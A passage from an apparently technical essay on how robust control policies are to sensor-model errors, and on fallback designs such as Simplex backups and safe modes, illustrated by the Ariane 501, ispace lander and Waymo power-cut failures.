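The sticky program ran out of its 23 gigabytes of memory on a Tiger problem with 14 states. It solved a rock problem with thousands of states, because Storm found that only two of that problem's 43,008 parameters affected the result. The number of relevant parameters therefore limits this method more than the size of the problem does. The largest non-sticky test, on a chain of 1.5 million states, took about half an hour, which is acceptable for a check that a designer runs before deployment.

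The theorems assume that the program computes the worst value exactly. The real programs approximate it to within about 10⁻⁷, and Kraske and colleagues leave the effect of this error on the computed δ to future work.

### A rover, a factory and a cancer test

The two kinds of adversary lead to different results in a small planetary rover problem. The rover can drive through a patch of sand or take a longer way round. The sand is passable if its grains are large and smooth or small and angular, and all four combinations of size and texture are equally likely. The rover measures size and texture once each, with 99% accuracy. Driving through passable sand earns 1 point, getting stuck earns 0, and going round earns 0.9.

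The rover decides wrongly when exactly one of its two readings is wrong, because two errors cancel out. With δ = 0.1, a sticky adversary lowers the accuracy of both measurements to 0.89, and the rover decides wrongly 19.6% of the time. A non-sticky adversary raises this to 20.7% by making the texture reading as accurate as possible whenever the size reading is wrong, so that a second error does not undo the first. The value falls from 0.940 to 0.852 with the sticky adversary and to 0.847 with the non-sticky one. For a loss of 10%, the admissible deviation is 0.1078 with the sticky adversary and 0.1006 with the non-sticky one.

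In a larger version, the rover also has to navigate a grid. Kraske and colleagues accepted a loss of 20% and obtained a non-sticky deviation of 0.2, which means the accuracy could fall from 0.99 to 0.79. They then simulated the worst case. Most of the loss came from the rover getting stuck more often when the sand was impassable. When the sand was passable, the rover took the longer way more often but still arrived.

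The method can also help in choosing between policies. Kraske and colleagues considered a factory that inspects parts, half of which are defective, and wants to avoid accepting defective ones. They compared a policy for a machine with 99% accuracy to one for a machine with about 90%. Both policies initially accepted about one defective part in a hundred, but the one for the less accurate machine tolerated much more additional error.

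A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose one policy accepts a part after a single pass from a machine that is wrong 1% of the time, and another requires two passes in a row from a machine that is wrong 10% of the time. Both accept 1% of defective parts. If the factory can tolerate accepting 4% of them, the first machine's error rate can rise to 4%, a deviation of 0.03. Because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the second machine's error rate can rise to 20%, a deviation of 0.10.

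The tolerance covers only what the reward measures. In the factory model, the reward does not penalize rejecting a good part or taking another measurement, so a policy that rejected every part would have an admissible deviation of 1.

The cancer model measures reward in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Its test misses 20% of early cancers and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. The policy waits four steps between tests and yields an average of 98.53 quality-adjusted life years. The admissible deviation reaches 1 when the acceptable loss is about 48 years, so the loss is no greater than that even with the worst test in the set.

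Kraske and colleagues say the test has limited influence, partly because they put the probability of having a cancer that would be fatal if untreated at only 0.0012. That figure matches the chance that a healthy person develops cancer, progresses to the invasive stage and dies in three successive steps (0.02 × 0.1 × 0.6). The risk over a lifetime is much higher. Without treatment, a healthy person in the model would die after about 62 steps on average. Losing 48 of the 98.53 years also removes nearly half of the policy's value, so the test matters more than their description suggests.

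### What the analysis cannot detect

The set gives zero probability to any observation that the nominal model rules out. Kraske and colleagues justify this by calling the assumption "common in the literature" on related problems. It also keeps the calculation well defined, since their controllers may have no next node for a new observation. But a Tiger controller could have δ = 1 and still stop working the first time the microphone goes silent.

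In the extreme case of perfect sensing, the nominal model gives one observation probability 1 for each action and state. All other observations must keep probability zero, so that observation must keep probability 1, and the set contains only the nominal model. The loss is therefore zero for every δ, and the program returns 1.

If the designer of the Tiger agent assumes perfect hearing, the best policy is to listen once and open the opposite door, which earns 9 points a round. If the true accuracy is p, the policy earns 110p − 101, so a fall to 0.996 reduces the reward by about 5%, and below 0.918 the agent loses points on average. The program would nevertheless return an admissible deviation of 1. If the designer had assumed an accuracy of 0.999 instead of 1, the program would have returned about 0.004 for a loss of 5%.

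This matters because Kraske and colleagues present the method as suitable for policies that treat the state as fully visible. For such a policy, the analysis is informative only if the nominal model is noisy. Their rover and factory models have noisy sensors, but in the standard rock-sampling problem the sensor is perfect when the robot stands on the rock's square. The 3 × 3 grid has 9 positions, 8 combinations of good and bad rocks, and 3 rocks to check, which gives 216 cases. In 24 of them, the robot stands on the rock it checks. Kraske and colleagues report 192 parameters, which is the number left after removing these 24 cases, so they seem to have treated those readings as perfect at every δ.

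### Adding noise and completing the policy

A designer can work around the assumption by changing the model and the policy before the analysis:

1. Add the missing observations, such as silence, to the list.
2. Give every observation that a fault could produce a small positive probability in each state where this could happen, including wrong readings from a supposedly perfect sensor.
3. Add an entry to the controller for each new observation at every node that could receive it.
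4. Recompute the nominal value and run the analysis with a floor no higher than the new probabilities.

Suppose the designer gives silence a probability of one in a million after each listen and considers two ways to complete the Tiger controller. One version stays at the same node and listens again, and the other opens a door at random. Their expected values under the new nominal model agree to within about 0.001 points. But for a loss of 85%, the first version has an admissible deviation of 0.047, while the second has one of about 0.02, because nature can now make silence common. The analysis can therefore distinguish a sensible response from a poor one when their expected values are nearly equal.

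The designer also needs to include the new controller entries. When a state's outgoing probabilities in the chain do not add up to 1, Kraske and colleagues' program rescales them so that they do. They added this step for unreachable states, where it is harmless. If someone added silence to the model but not to the controller, the same step would probably remove silence from the calculation without warning.

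A dead microphone is still outside both controllers' tolerance, because it makes every listen silent and so changes the probability of silence by almost 1, far more than 0.047. The version that keeps listening would lose 1 point a step forever, for a discounted value of −20. The designer would have to evaluate that fault separately and decide how the agent should respond.

### Bounds based on the distance between models

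In *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025) use the distance between an assumed model and the true one to derive a limit on the loss. Their theory allows errors in the dynamics as well as the sensors, and also covers continuous states and observations.

They measure the distance between two sensor models by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities and taking the largest total for any state. If the accuracy of a sensor with two readings changes by 0.01, both probabilities move by 0.01 and the distance is 0.02. Let d_T and d_Z be the distances for the dynamics and the sensors. For a policy that is optimal in the assumed model, one of their results limits the loss compared with the best policy for the true model:

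loss ≤ [2γK₁ ÷ ((1 − γ)²(1 − γK₂))] × (3D/2) × (d_T + d_Z).

Here D is the largest distance between two states, K₁ limits how fast the cost changes from one state to another, and K₂ limits how strongly a difference in the current belief affects the next one. The result requires γK₂ to be below 1.

The limit can be very loose. Suppose D and K₁ are both 1, K₂ is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.95, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The total cost can then never exceed 20, but the formula gives a limit of 43 on the loss when the sensor's accuracy changes by 0.01, so it restricts nothing. If the assumed model meets the same conditions with the same constants, another of their results lowers the limit to 2.2.

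The conditions exclude some simple problems, such as the Tiger problem, where K₂ would be 2.4 and γK₂ would be 2.28, because listening does not move the tiger or make different beliefs more alike. Demirci and colleagues' alternative conditions fail for the same reason. Their general theorem on the distance between belief updates needs no such conditions, but it does not limit the loss by itself.

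The formula also assumes that the agent updates its belief with the true sensor model, even though it planned its policy for a different one. A Tiger controller does not do this, because its rule for changing nodes comes from the nominal model. For an agent that also updates its belief with the wrong model, Demirci and colleagues add a term that depends on the average distance between its belief and the correct one.

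Unlike the set of Kraske and colleagues, this distance can account for observations that the assumed model doesn't predict. If the true microphone is silent 1% of the time and the assumed one never is, the distance is 0.02 and the theory still applies. However, for an agent that uses the wrong model, Demirci and colleagues assume that the belief update gives a result for every observation. In the Tiger problem, someone must therefore already have chosen what the agent believes after silence.

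A designer could also divide an acceptable loss by the formula's constant to get a safe distance. This would not require examining the policy's individual actions, but it therefore could not distinguish a fragile policy from a tolerant one. Kraske and colleagues' method requires the complete controller, but it finds the worst case for that controller.

### Mapping the tolerable sensor models

A single δ does not show which probabilities matter most. Suppose wear reduces the microphone's accuracy to 0.75 when the tiger is on the left, while a repair raises it to 0.95 when the tiger is on the right. The five-node controller would still earn about 0.44 points a step. If the accuracy were 0.75 on both sides, the controller would lose 1 point a step. Both sensors differ from the nominal one by 0.10, and the admissible deviation has to exclude both because it depends only on the worst model at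 each distance. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not measure the effect of each sensor probability separately.

Parameter synthesis can give a more detailed answer. In *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2019) divide the space of possible parameter values into regions where a system meets a requirement and regions where it does not. For the Tiger controller, the result would be a map with two axes, one for the observation accuracy at each of the tiger's two positions. It would show that accuracies of 0.75 and 0.95 are acceptable, but 0.75 for both is not.

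Their own example is a method for simulating a die with two biased coins. If the coins land heads with probabilities p and q, the method produces a two with probability

p(1 − p)(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq).

With fair coins this probability is 1/6, and with p = 0.4 and q = 0.7 it is 0.1. If the requirement is a probability of at least 0.15, the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable coins is a curve. Exact boundaries are hard to compute for larger systems, so Junges and colleagues usually cover most of the space with rectangles that are entirely acceptable or entirely unacceptable, and leave a thin strip near the boundary undecided. In their example, the rectangles cover 95% of the space.

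*Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022), a survey of the field, reports that current algorithms can analyse models with millions of states and thousands of parameters. A complete map may still be infeasible at that scale, since the survey covers several kinds of question and finding one set of acceptable values is usually much easier than classifying a whole region. The sticky Tiger tests, which used parameter lifting, failed with only ten relevant parameters.

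Kraske and colleagues could have adapted the method of Junges and colleagues, but they needed only one number. Bisection finds that number without a map of acceptable microphones, and in the non-sticky case it also avoids parameter synthesis. Kraske and colleagues cite the work of Junges and colleagues among the studies that keep zero probabilities at zero, so the map would also leave out silence unless the designer had already included it in the model.

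## Default responses to unexpected observations

A default response is what a system does when its policy has no planned action for the observation it receives. It can cover even observations that nobody foresaw, whereas a designer can add an observation to the model, such as silence in the Tiger problem, only after thinking of it. A default response consists of a test for when to use it and an action to take. The nominal model supplies neither, so engineers have to design and check both separately from it.

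### An "unknown" observation

The simplest approach is to add a catch-all observation, "unknown", to the model's list. A program reports it whenever the microphone's input is anything other than a growl from the left or right. Each controller node then needs one more entry, which gives the same response to silence, thunder and a barking dog.

The action may have to be new as well, since listening and opening doors are little use to an agent with a loose cable. Suppose the designer adds a fourth action, calling a technician, which loses the agent 5 points. After one silence, the agent can call at once, or listen again and call only if it hears nothing a second time. Calling at once wastes 5 points if the silence was a passing glitch. Listening again wastes 1 point if the cable is loose, and nothing if the silence was a glitch, because the agent needed another growl anyway. So listening again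 is better unless the probability of a loose cable is above 5/6. The designer still has to guess this probability, but only accurately enough to tell whether it is above 5/6.

A catch-all works for the microphone because the model predicts only two sounds. It does not work for a camera, because almost every image differs from all earlier ones and so no list can separate expected images from unexpected ones.

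### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers identify unfamiliar inputs with a detector that scores each input, for example by its distance from the training data or by the network's uncertainty about it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system switches to the default response. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms.

A common benchmark measure sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then reports how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. This makes detectors easy to compare, but it fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. A robot that checks its camera once a second would have 180 false alarms an hour. The table shows the effect of stricter thresholds for an imaginary detector, if one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar:

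| Familiar inputs that cause an alarm | Unfamiliar inputs caught | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 180 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 80% | 36 | 0.79% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 3.6 | 4.8% |

Even the first row could be acceptable if false alarms did little harm. Suppose each stop loses 1 point, and stopping for a truly unfamiliar input prevents an accident that would lose 1,000. An alarm then saves 1.9 points on average and loses 1. But if a sudden stop also has a one in 500 chance of causing an equally bad accident, the average loss rises to 3 points, and the robot would do better without the detector.

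The robot could also wait for three alarms in a row. If errors in successive seconds were independent, this would reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.0125%, or about one every two hours. But successive images are usually alike, so the real improvement would be smaller. The robot would also respond two seconds later.

The right balance between missed dangers and false alarms depends on the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) compares lift doors with Auto GCAS, which takes over from the pilot of an F-16 fighter to avoid hitting the ground. Lift doors should hardly ever miss a person, and false alarms matter less because people can usually take the stairs. On the F-16, false alarms have to be very rare. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off and so lose its protection.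 The designers therefore measured when pilots felt they had to recover from a dive, and set a target of acting only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

Benchmark results depend on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers chose, so a detector may do much worse on ones they did not think of.

A detector that examines one input at a time also misses the worn microphone, but an alarm that counts disagreements between pairs of growls can catch it. The worn microphone makes 37.5% of pairs disagree, instead of the nominal 25.5%. An alarm that goes off when more than 63 of 200 pairs disagree has about a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detecting the wear. But the agent needs about 125 rounds with the worn microphone to collect 200 pairs, and it loses more than 500 points in that time.

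### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs a high-performing controller that is too complicated to verify, such as a neural network, with a simple backup that engineers can prove safe. A decision module switches to the backup when necessary.

The system has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to keep it safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but the brakes can no longer prevent a crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the backup, starting there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. The speeding car's state is admissible but not recoverable.

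Let R be the set of recoverable states, and let F(x, u) be the state that follows one control period after state x if the main controller's command is u. The switching rule is:

use u if F(x, u) is in R; otherwise use the backup's command.

If the system starts in R, its next state is also in R, either because the decision module checked that it would be or because the backup keeps the system there. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system never leaves R. A rule that switched to the backup only after the system had left R would switch too late for the backup to help.

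Suppose the hospital robot approaches a wall at 2 metres per second, can speed up or brake at 1 metre per second squared, and checks its state ten times a second. If the main controller commands acceleration, the robot will cover 0.205 metres in the next period, reach 2.1 metres per second, and then need another 2.205 metres to stop. The decision module must reject this command if the wall is less than 2.41 metres away. If the command is to hold speed, the robot will cover 0.2 metres in the next period and need 2²/2 = 2 metres to stop, so 2.2 metres is enough. A simpler rule always leaves enough room for the worst possible command, so the robot would brake at 2.41 metres in both cases.

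The proof depends on the assumed dynamics. If a wet floor halves the assumed braking rate and the backup takes control 2.205 metres from the wall at 2.1 metres per second, the robot will still hit the wall at about 1.5 metres per second. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) similarly concludes that a safe switching rule is limited by how engineers characterize the recoverable region.

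Designers can compute this region in advance, which is often infeasible for complicated systems, or have the decision module simulate the backup during operation. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such forecasts become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they extend.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the guarantee requires the backup and the decision module to run correctly, because the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller.

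The rule also assumes that the decision module has the correct state x. If the robot's distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, adding 0.3 metres to the margin is enough. But if the sensor reports the wall at 5 metres when it is 2 metres away, the decision module approves the command that causes the crash. Simplex was designed to protect against bad commands, but a wrong observation can mislead the main controller, the decision module and the backup at the same time.

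*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the idea to perception as well as control. It notes that running several copies of the same program does not protect against shared design errors, and recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) shows that a backup can work in practice. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

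Its designers had also analysed when this manoeuvre would be dangerous. The system must not start it during landing or refuelling, at too low a speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. If the navigation unit were faulty, for example, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers ranked the requirements "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

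### Safe mode and the minimal risk condition

A backup needs a state in which the system can safely remain. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a ground vehicle can stop, an aeroplane can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

A spacecraft's default response is safe mode, in which it turns off nonessential equipment, points its solar panels at the Sun, and waits for instructions from Earth. For automated vehicles, SAE International defines a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Both defaults give people time to find the fault, so neither requires the system to diagnose it.

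A default of stopping or waiting works only where waiting is safe. A spacecraft coasting between planets can often wait for days, but one descending to the Moon on its engines can't. A stopped car is less dangerous in a car park than at a junction. The value of a default therefore depends on the situation that triggers it, which may differ from the one its designers analysed.

### Controllers built from written assumptions

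Some controllers come with a logical proof instead of an expected value. In reactive synthesis, engineers specify assumptions A about the environment and guarantees G about the system's behaviour. A program then searches for a controller that makes "A implies G" true in every possible run.

Suppose a hospital robot's controller must satisfy "A implies G", where A is the assumption that doors open within ten seconds of a request, and G is the guarantee that the robot reaches the ward and never blocks a fire exit. This specification is true whenever A is false. If a door jams, the controller therefore meets it whatever the robot does next, even if the robot parks in front of a fire exit. The controller could also meet it by parking the robot against a door so that the door cannot open.

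A designer can prevent the worst of this by requiring the safety guarantee unconditionally and making only the delivery depend on the doors. This is best when the harm would be irreversible, but it isn't always possible. For example, no controller can guarantee that nobody will walk into the robot.

Other methods make the guarantee weaken gradually:

- Roderick Bloem and colleagues (2009) proposed limiting the system's failures to a fixed multiple of the failures in its surroundings. With a multiple of two, one jammed door could excuse at most about two late deliveries.
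- Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu (2014) designed controllers that keep their guarantees through up to k violations, as long as a sufficiently long period without violations follows before more occur.
- Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider (2016) developed a logic that grades how far a condition falls short of always holding. It may hold from some moment onwards, again and again, at least once, or never. The guarantee must then hold at least as well as the assumption. If the doors fail at first but work from some day onwards, the robot must also behave correctly from some later moment onwards.

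Tabuada and Neider's rule still permits any finite number of failures before that moment, so it suits late deliveries better than collisions. None of these methods adds missing inputs to a specification. The specification can describe a jammed door, even though the jam violates the assumption, but a failed door sensor may produce a signal that the specification doesn't include.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines backup controllers with contracts that specify what each component assumes about its environment and what it guarantees. Engineers use those assumptions to derive each component's rule for switching to a backup controller, so they don't have to analyse the whole system at once. But if an assumption about the environment is wrong, the switching rule can be wrong too.

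### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight, about 39 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine. The two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby, had shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the shutdowns to one number that was too large.

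The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of overflow but protected only four, because they had a target of using at most 80% of the computer's capacity. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

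The assumption was true on Ariane 4, the earlier rocket from which the software came almost unchanged. On Ariane 4's flight path, the variable could not reach the limit while the software was using it. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Lions found no evidence that the engineers had used trajectory data from any rocket to check the three variables, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Ariane 4's successful flights had therefore not exposed the weakness in their reasoning.

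The calculation was needed only before launch, to align the unit. The software kept it running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement from Ariane 4, where this had made it possible to restart an interrupted countdown quickly.

When the conversion failed, the software followed its default response to any exception, which was to report the failure, store the details and shut down the processor. Shutting down is sensible after a random hardware fault, because the other unit can take over. If each unit failed independently on one flight in 10,000, both would fail on only one in 100 million. But both units ran the same software on the same flight, so both failed for the same reason, the standby first and the active unit 0.05 seconds later.

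The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, and the force of the air tore it apart.

The designers had planned the shutdown for a fault in one unit, not for an error common to both. Lions concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the problem. The corrective measures listed in ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* include simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics. The board also recommended that engineers identify the implicit assumptions in all flight software and never let a sensor stop sending its best estimate.

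### ispace's first lunar landing

A system can also fail by continuing on its best estimate. On 26 April 2023, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace descended towards the Moon while its software compared measured altitudes with estimated ones. According to ispace (2023), a filter rejected any measurement too far from the estimate. The filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor failed.

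As the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 kilometres. Its altitude sensor, which SpaceNews identifies as a laser rangefinder, measured a sharp rise. The reading was correct, but it differed from the software's estimate by more than the designers had expected, so the software treated it as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on.

Such a filter can get stuck on a wrong estimate. Suppose the estimate is 8 kilometres and the filter rejects any reading more than 1 kilometre from it. The ground drops by 3 kilometres and the sensor reads 11. The filter rejects the reading, so the estimate stays 3 kilometres too low, and the filter rejects the next reading for the same reason.

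The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre per second, with an estimated altitude of zero but an actual altitude of about 5 kilometres. It continued to descend slowly until its fuel ran out, then probably fell to the surface. An object dropped from 5 kilometres on the Moon hits the surface at roughly 125 metres per second.

ispace had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. It ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. The filter was therefore a planned response to a faulty sensor that ispace had not properly tested with a working sensor above a cliff.

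A second check might have distinguished a working sensor from a faulty one. After the cliff, a working sensor's readings would again have changed in step with the lander's motion, which is unlikely for a sensor returning random values. But a faulty sensor whose readings were all 3 kilometres too high would also pass this check, so readings from a single sensor are not always enough to show whether it is working.

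ispace's second lander also crashed. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports that the company had modified the software and chosen the approach to the landing site carefully. The second crash alone does not show whether those changes worked.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis there are programmed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

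A car that has asked for confirmation waits for the answer. This default is reasonable when only a few traffic lights fail, because a worker will probably be free soon. In the power cut, the system could handle each observation of a dark light, but there were far more of them than normal.

In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports few problems in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above the usual number and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

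A small excess of requests can cause long delays. If remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive, the queue grows by 2 a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next request will take 6 minutes to reach a worker. Cars send no further requests while they wait, which limits the queue, but each one may block other traffic. Stanford CIS, a law school centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

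Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Not all of these were at dark lights, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches the remaining 4% of Waymo's stops. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

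Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in confirmation requests about dark traffic lights, and it can now mark a region as having a power cut. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Waymo's product director as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo evidently considers many of these requests unnecessary in a known power cut, which makes them much like false alarms. A single request was a small burden, but they became a large one when hundreds of cars shared the same remote workers.

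Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo stated in its filing that the event raises no safety or reliability issue for the Commission's current rule-making. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman calls for regulators to require proof that robotaxis can also handle an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations in case of catastrophic failure. The new region marker addresses dark traffic lights, but an earthquake could also block roads and cut the connection between the cars and the people who send them instructions.
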